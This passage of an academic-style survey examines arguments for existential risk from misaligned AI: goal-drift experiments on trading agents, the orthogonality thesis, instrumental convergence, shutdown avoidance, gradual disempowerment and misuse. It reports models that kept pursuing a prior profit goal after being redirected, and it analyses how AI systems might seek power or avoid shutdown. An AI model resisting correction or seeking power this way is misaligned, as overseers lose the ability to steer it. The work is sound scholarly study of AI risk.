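Experiments on goal drift test more directly whether a system keeps a goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated share portfolio. Each model was given a goal, such as maximising profit, and then received news stories and emails from colleagues that pushed it towards a conflicting one, such as cutting carbon emissions. Drift scores could range from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.93. Firmer instructions reduced drift considerably, and the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

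Arike and colleagues also had models pursue a temporary goal as a means and then return to the original one. All four models drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. The researchers treat this as an early sign of intrinsification, in which a system comes to pursue a means, such as money or power, for its own sake. In the two-state model, intrinsification could make a safe line dangerous.

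Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the share-trading test with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. This counts against relying on unstable goals for protection. They point out that the risk of deception is currently limited because agents can't hold a goal over long tasks, and that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. When they replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal partway through one test, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

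These goals came from the models' instructions, so the results may not apply to final goals. Newer models also often drifted in the same direction when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, even if they had shown no drift when starting from scratch. Some models seemed to recognise the correct goal and still failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently stayed on its goal across the tests. A more capable system can therefore adopt a goal from a weaker predecessor without retraining, by reading the record of what the predecessor did.

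## Rebuilding the argument without the orthogonality thesis

Several philosophers and AI researchers have stated the catastrophe argument without listing the orthogonality thesis as a premise. Their arguments may still depend on it, because a premise about training or deployment may already imply something about the goals capable systems can have.

A deletion test can show whether any of the listed premises contains a claim about goals. Suppose the some-goal premise is false, so that no agent capable enough to cause a catastrophe can have a dangerous goal. If this makes one of the listed premises false, that premise contained a claim about goals. If every premise could still be true, the argument doesn't depend on capable agents having dangerous goals.

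### Where goals enter Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His premises concern systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. And their models of the world represent fairly accurately what power over people would achieve. The table gives his six premises, using Thorstad's labels, and Carlsmith's 2021 estimates.

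| Premise | Content | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will be able to build such systems, and afford to | 65% |
| Incentives | They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% |
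| Disempowerment | This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true, and multiplying the estimates gives about 5%. That was Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

None of the six premises mentions the range of possible goals. Carlsmith brings in goals with the phrase "because of problems with their objectives", which he applies to both alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He distinguishes such problems from incompetence. If an AI meant to make money on the stock market loses it through a bad forecast, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. The behaviour would be misaligned if the AI were trying to do something other than make money.

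The deletion test at first seems to make the alignment difficulty premise false. That premise compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe systems, and if every capable system were safe, nobody could build a capable unsafe one. The premise's probability would drop from 40% to zero, making the product of the premises' probabilities zero as well.

This is right if "safe" means never seeking power in unintended ways, but a system without a dangerous goal might still seek power in minor unintended ways. Carlsmith mentions a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys instructions. If most systems had faults like this, the alignment difficulty premise could be true even though no system threatened humanity. The premise about disempowerment would then be false instead.

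The supposition that every agent *capable of catastrophe* is safe also does not rule out a million weaker systems with dangerous goals. Carlsmith's systems have to beat humans only at some important tasks, so each might be too weak to cause a catastrophe by itself, but he allows their power-seeking to add up. All six premises could therefore be true even under this supposition. To rule this out, the supposition has to cover groups of systems as well as single ones.

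With those qualifications, the claim about goals enters the argument mainly through alignment difficulty, which makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary as a separate premise. If people can build systems that are attractive to deploy but whose faulty objectives lead them to disempower humanity, then such systems are possible, whether or not any system could have the goal of counting grains of sand. But alignment difficulty doesn't establish that people will deploy such systems. Nearly all bridges stay up, even though a bridge that stays up is much harder to build than one that falls down. Carlsmith therefore also needs the premise about power-seeking, which concerns deployed systems.

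*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates these premises as the simpler predictions that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. This version is easier to compare with evidence because it makes no claim about how hard one kind of system is to build compared with another.

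### Claims about goals inside a conditional

Dung's argument for human disempowerment, from 2024, is a chain of conditionals. Leaving out the deadline of 2100, it runs:

1. People will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI with that capability will try to disempower humanity.
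5. If such AI tries, it will succeed.

Dung says an AI is capable of something when it would succeed at it if it tried, so the last step is true almost by definition. He calls an AI misaligned if it does not try to do what its designers want.

The step about misalignment can remain true under the deletion test. Suppose a terrorist tries to build an AI that will kill everyone. If no capable agent can have that goal, the terrorist ends up with an AI that refuses. This AI is misaligned by Dung's definition, even though its refusal is good for humanity. The argument fails at the next step, from being misaligned to trying to disempower humanity.

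Dung uses a form of the orthogonality thesis, but only to support the step about misalignment. He argues that skill at achieving goals puts few constraints on what the goals are, so misalignment is at least possible. He then gives separate reasons to think it likely: people can't list everything they care about, a system may not carry its goals over correctly to new situations, and designers may not get a second chance with a system that can overpower them.

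These reasons alone do not make the thesis redundant, even though anything likely is possible, because much of the evidence for them comes from systems too weak to overpower anyone. A reader could accept all of that evidence and still think that greater capability will correct the goals, as some convergence theses imply. To extend the evidence to more powerful systems, Dung has to assume that the faults would not disappear as capability increases. This assumption is much weaker than the orthogonality thesis, since it concerns only the faults that real training produces and only the range of capability between present systems and dangerous ones. Carlsmith's argument depends on the same assumption.

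Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Mere political control by AI doesn't count.

They then describe four protections, any one of which would let humanity survive. Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, or people might ban it. If neither happens, the AI's goals might prevent it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to destroy it. The probability of destruction is the probability that all four protections fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the probability of destruction would be 0.5^4, or about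 6%. Under the deletion test, the protection from goals cannot fail, so the probability is zero. The second premise is then false if extremely powerful AI arrives.

The second premise therefore contains an implicit claim about goals. The claim is fairly weak, because Cappelen and colleagues set a low standard for safe goals. Humanity could survive alongside systems that did not care about it, as long as they had no reason to destroy it. Such systems might think only about obscure mathematics, or fly off into space.

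The case for expecting worse goals than these is mostly economic. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and those companies often conflict with one another. An AI that left for another planet would be no use to its makers, so they would build one that stayed. These are reasons to expect certain goals, and the orthogonality thesis does not provide such reasons. But they assume that an extremely powerful AI worker could keep serving a narrow interest, which a believer in moral convergence would deny.

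### Orthogonality as an answer to an objection

Bales and colleagues organise the argument around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why people would deploy such systems anyway. They answer these questions without mentioning orthogonality, then use it to answer the objection that systems as intelligent as people might come to share human motives.

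A premise is different from an answer to an objection. Someone who argues that a shop will be open because it is Tuesday doesn't need to say that today isn't a public holiday unless somebody raises the possibility. The orthogonality thesis similarly answers an objection here, although Bales and colleagues also describe the argument as relying on it.

The orthogonality thesis answers only part of the objection. If the objection is that capable systems *must* come to share human motives, both the thesis and the some-goal premise contradict it. But as Bales and colleagues state the objection, catastrophic power-seeking "might then be rare", and dangerous goals could be rare even if any goal is possible.

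If every capable system were safe, the argument would fail at the question about catastrophe. Safe systems might still seek power, but they would not use it to ruin people.

Bales and colleagues also note that orthogonality and instrumental convergence both assume AI systems will have goals. They report that Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, thinks advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. If all powerful AI lacked such goals, the deletion test's supposition would be trivially true, since a system with no goals has no dangerous ones.

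Breaking a system into simple parts may not prevent it from having goals. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. None of the programs is trying to make the company money, but together they behave like a system that is. Carlsmith therefore includes planning in pursuit of objectives in his definition of the systems his argument concerns. He addresses whether people will build such systems in his premises about possibility and incentives.

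Yudkowsky and Soares also use orthogonality to answer an objection in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central thesis is that training would give AI strange preferences and that a powerful AI with such preferences would kill everyone. If every capable agent were safe, the second claim would be false, though the first could still be true because strange preferences can be harmless.

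*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this thesis rests on an analogy with natural selection. Defending orthogonality would not answer that objection, because a critic can accept that an AI could want almost anything and still ask why training would make it want something lethal. The charge of unfalsifiability in the paper's title fits the second part of the thesis better than the first. Experiments can test whether training gives models preferences nobody intended, as the work on emergent misalignment did, but nobody can safely test what an AI more powerful than humanity would do with those preferences. For catastrophe to be nearly certain, as the book's title claims, both parts would also have to be nearly certain.

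The table compares the five reconstructions.

| Reconstruction | What fails if every capable agent is safe | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Alignment difficulty, or disempowerment if the unintended power-seeking is mild | Removed, with a weaker claim left implicit |
| Dung | The step from misaligned AI to AI that tries to disempower humanity | Weakened to a supporting reason |
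| Bales and colleagues | The answer about why power leads to catastrophe | Kept, as an answer to an objection |
| Cappelen and colleagues | The premise that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Removed, with a weaker claim left implicit |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The claim that strange preferences would lead a powerful AI to kill everyone | Kept, as an answer to an objection |

### The burden moves to power-seeking

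The claim that some systems will be misaligned is easier to defend than the claim that some will be like the paperclip maximiser. But a paperclip maximiser by definition has no concern for people, so once it is powerful enough, little more is needed to explain why it would harm them. A misaligned system might only overvalue green tea, which would not by itself explain why it would harm people. The more writers weaken the premise about goals, the more they must rely on instrumental convergence to explain a catastrophe.

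Invented numbers show the exchange. Suppose 18 in 1,000 capable systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

| What is wrong with the system's goals | Share of systems | Share of those that would seek catastrophic power | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| They differ in some way from what people want | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| They give people far too little weight | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018 |
| They give people no weight, and more resources always serve them | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |

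Moving from the bottom row to the top makes the claim about goals true of fifty times as many systems, but the claim about power is then true of a share of those systems only a fiftieth as large. The product stays the same because the facts have not changed. Multiplying 0.9 from the top row by 1 from the bottom row would wrongly make a catastrophic system look 90% likely.

Thorstad (2026) asks how much instrumental convergence the catastrophe argument needs, and the same question can be asked about orthogonality. The weakest version of instrumental convergence, which he calls goal realisation, is the claim that power would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds that they would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

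Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from goal realisation to goal pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad argues that only the thesis of catastrophic goal pursuit is enough for the argument, and that both leading defences of this thesis fail.

One defence is that people will deploy many misaligned agents, which would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment, but thinks the known examples fall far short of what the defence requires. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that systems with a broad understanding of the world would make such mistakes on a larger scale. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research.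 It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes one. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing a goal on its own, or after the kind of fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misaligned. Thorstad is right, though, that a model like this is very different from a machine that takes a one-line instruction literally.

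The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent can either be shut down or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

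Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland. Suppose the designers don't switch the agent off but send it permanently to Dreamland, where it can move among many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states, and six different rewards are distributed among those four states and A and B, the best state is in Dreamland two times in three. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to go to Dreamland.

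A defender can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to make AI harmless. Or she can reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between kinds of sheep-counting. Thorstad finds that reply reasonable, but a defender who makes it gives up the method of counting states that supported the original result. The counting argument about goals has a similar problem, since dividing the paperclip goal by colour made it look more probable.

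He also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

These objections seem to defeat any attempt to show from the mathematics alone that an AI would pursue its goals catastrophically, but they don't show that AI will have scruples. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning were far from perfect. However, as Dung argued about moral knowledge in general, an agent can draw that conclusion without caring about it, and whether it would care again depends on its goals.

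### What defenders can reply

Carlsmith anticipates the objection that people rarely pursue great power. He answers that for most of them it isn't worth the effort. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A powerful AI might find many kinds of power that easy to get.

However, the cheque harms nobody, whereas Thorstad's bank robbery harms people. The two examples suggest that people take power when it is easy and their consciences allow it. Carlsmith's reply deals with how easy it is but not with conscience, as he recognises when he describes human power-seeking "unchecked by ethics" as dangerous.

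Carlsmith has a better point about planning. Suppose a system plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, and its model of the world accurately represents that power would help. It will then seek power unless it objects to doing so or leaves out such plans whenever they would be useful. Carlsmith thinks the second would be hard to arrange, though he allows that training might do it by penalising power-seeking. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim for this reason.

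Defenders can also question the words "a wide range of intelligent agents" in Thorstad's claim of catastrophic goal pursuit. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* deployed systems will seek power. If people deploy thousands of different systems, a small minority might be enough to cause a catastrophe, as long as the well-behaved majority could not stop them. Those few would still have to seek power to a catastrophic degree, so this reply only reduces the number of agents the claim has to cover.

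In a related exchange with Cappelen and colleagues, Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) points out that conflict need not end in destruction. Nation states often come into conflict as they pursue their own interests, but it does not follow that they will wipe out humanity. Similarly, a father may want some power to look after his children without always wanting more. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, the AI's best way to achieve everything it wants is to seek power, even if doing so destroys humanity.

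In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues largely accept these points but deny that they need the stronger claim. They argue only that there is a real chance of AI having the wrong goals, and they treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to consider that more likely. They add that states restrain one another partly through fear of retaliation, and that this fear might not restrain a vastly more powerful AI.

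They also suggest making the argument more specific by asking how people will treat AI systems. A system that people constantly replaced, exploited and thwarted would have more reason to turn on them. The estimate then multiplies three probabilities: that the AI wants power and survival, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe occurs if both are true. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 4.8%, which is about as large a contribution as they have in mind.

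This reply is a good defense of the claim that catastrophe is probable enough to worry about, but it does not defend their original premise that extremely powerful AI *will* destroy humanity. Svarc's demand is reasonable for that premise.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some arguments do not need misaligned goals. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that even incremental progress in AI poses a substantial risk that people will lose control of their future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems (quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*). The cause would be competition, as machines became better or cheaper than people at almost everything society needs done, including work, decision making, art and companionship.

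Governments usually pay some attention to their citizens because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that got its revenue from automated companies and used robots as soldiers would need its citizens much less. Similarly, companies need workers, who might strike, and customers, who might leave. Each decision to replace a person with a machine could be sensible for whoever made it but slightly reduce the influence of people in general.

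This argument passes the deletion test. Its premises could all be true even if every AI system did its job, obeyed its owner and had no dangerous goals. The harm would come from the combined actions of many systems working for competing owners.

This argument does make a different assumption about goals, which is that AI systems will not protect human influence on their own initiative. If every capable system cared deeply about people keeping control, the systems might refuse some jobs, warn the public, or help governments agree on limits. Fox and Shulman's slogan that superintelligence does not imply benevolence is slightly too weak for the paperclip argument, but it is close to what this argument needs, provided that the systems people deploy lack that kind of benevolence. The argument also assumes things about people and institutions, for example that companies and governments will keep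 replacing people even when the total effect is bad for everyone.

Critics can question whether losing influence would be a catastrophe. Many retired people live comfortably off savings although nobody needs their work, and humanity might likewise live off its property. But retired people rely on courts and governments that still answer to human beings, and it is unclear whether those institutions would keep protecting human property once they no longer depended on people.

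The argument also depends on what "disempowerment" means. Thorstad mentions work by Adam Bales that distinguishes three notions of it, and many cases would fall well short of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues define destruction in a way that excludes people who lose political control but still run their own lives. But they would count even fairly weak AI as extremely powerful, for the purposes of their argument, if it led to extinction over several hundred years. Gradual disempowerment can therefore make their two premises true, but only if it ends in extinction, near-extinction or the loss of meaningful choice.

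### Deliberate misuse

The dangerous goal can come from a person who wants to kill millions instead of from a misaligned AI. Misuse can take two forms, which require different assumptions about an AI's goals.

In one scenario, somebody builds an AI that wants to destroy humanity. This is possible only if a capable AI can have such a goal, so the scenario fails the deletion test. It doesn't require training to go wrong, because the builder gets the AI he wanted. Dung thinks that if many people could build AI powerful enough to overpower humanity, some of them would do this on purpose or through recklessness.

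In the other form, the AI only helps. It might design a virus for a terrorist group because it follows instructions, or because the group has divided the work into tasks that look harmless. The AI might even have no goals of its own. The assumptions are that somebody with a dangerous goal gets access to the system and that the system doesn't reliably refuse or see through the deception. This form can survive the deletion test, since a well-meaning AI can be fooled.

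If a group can count as a single agent, then the terrorists and their AI together are an agent that is both capable and dangerous, and the argument still relies on the some-goal premise. But this doesn't help a critic who hopes that intelligence brings good goals, because most of the intelligence is in the machine and the goal comes from the people using it.
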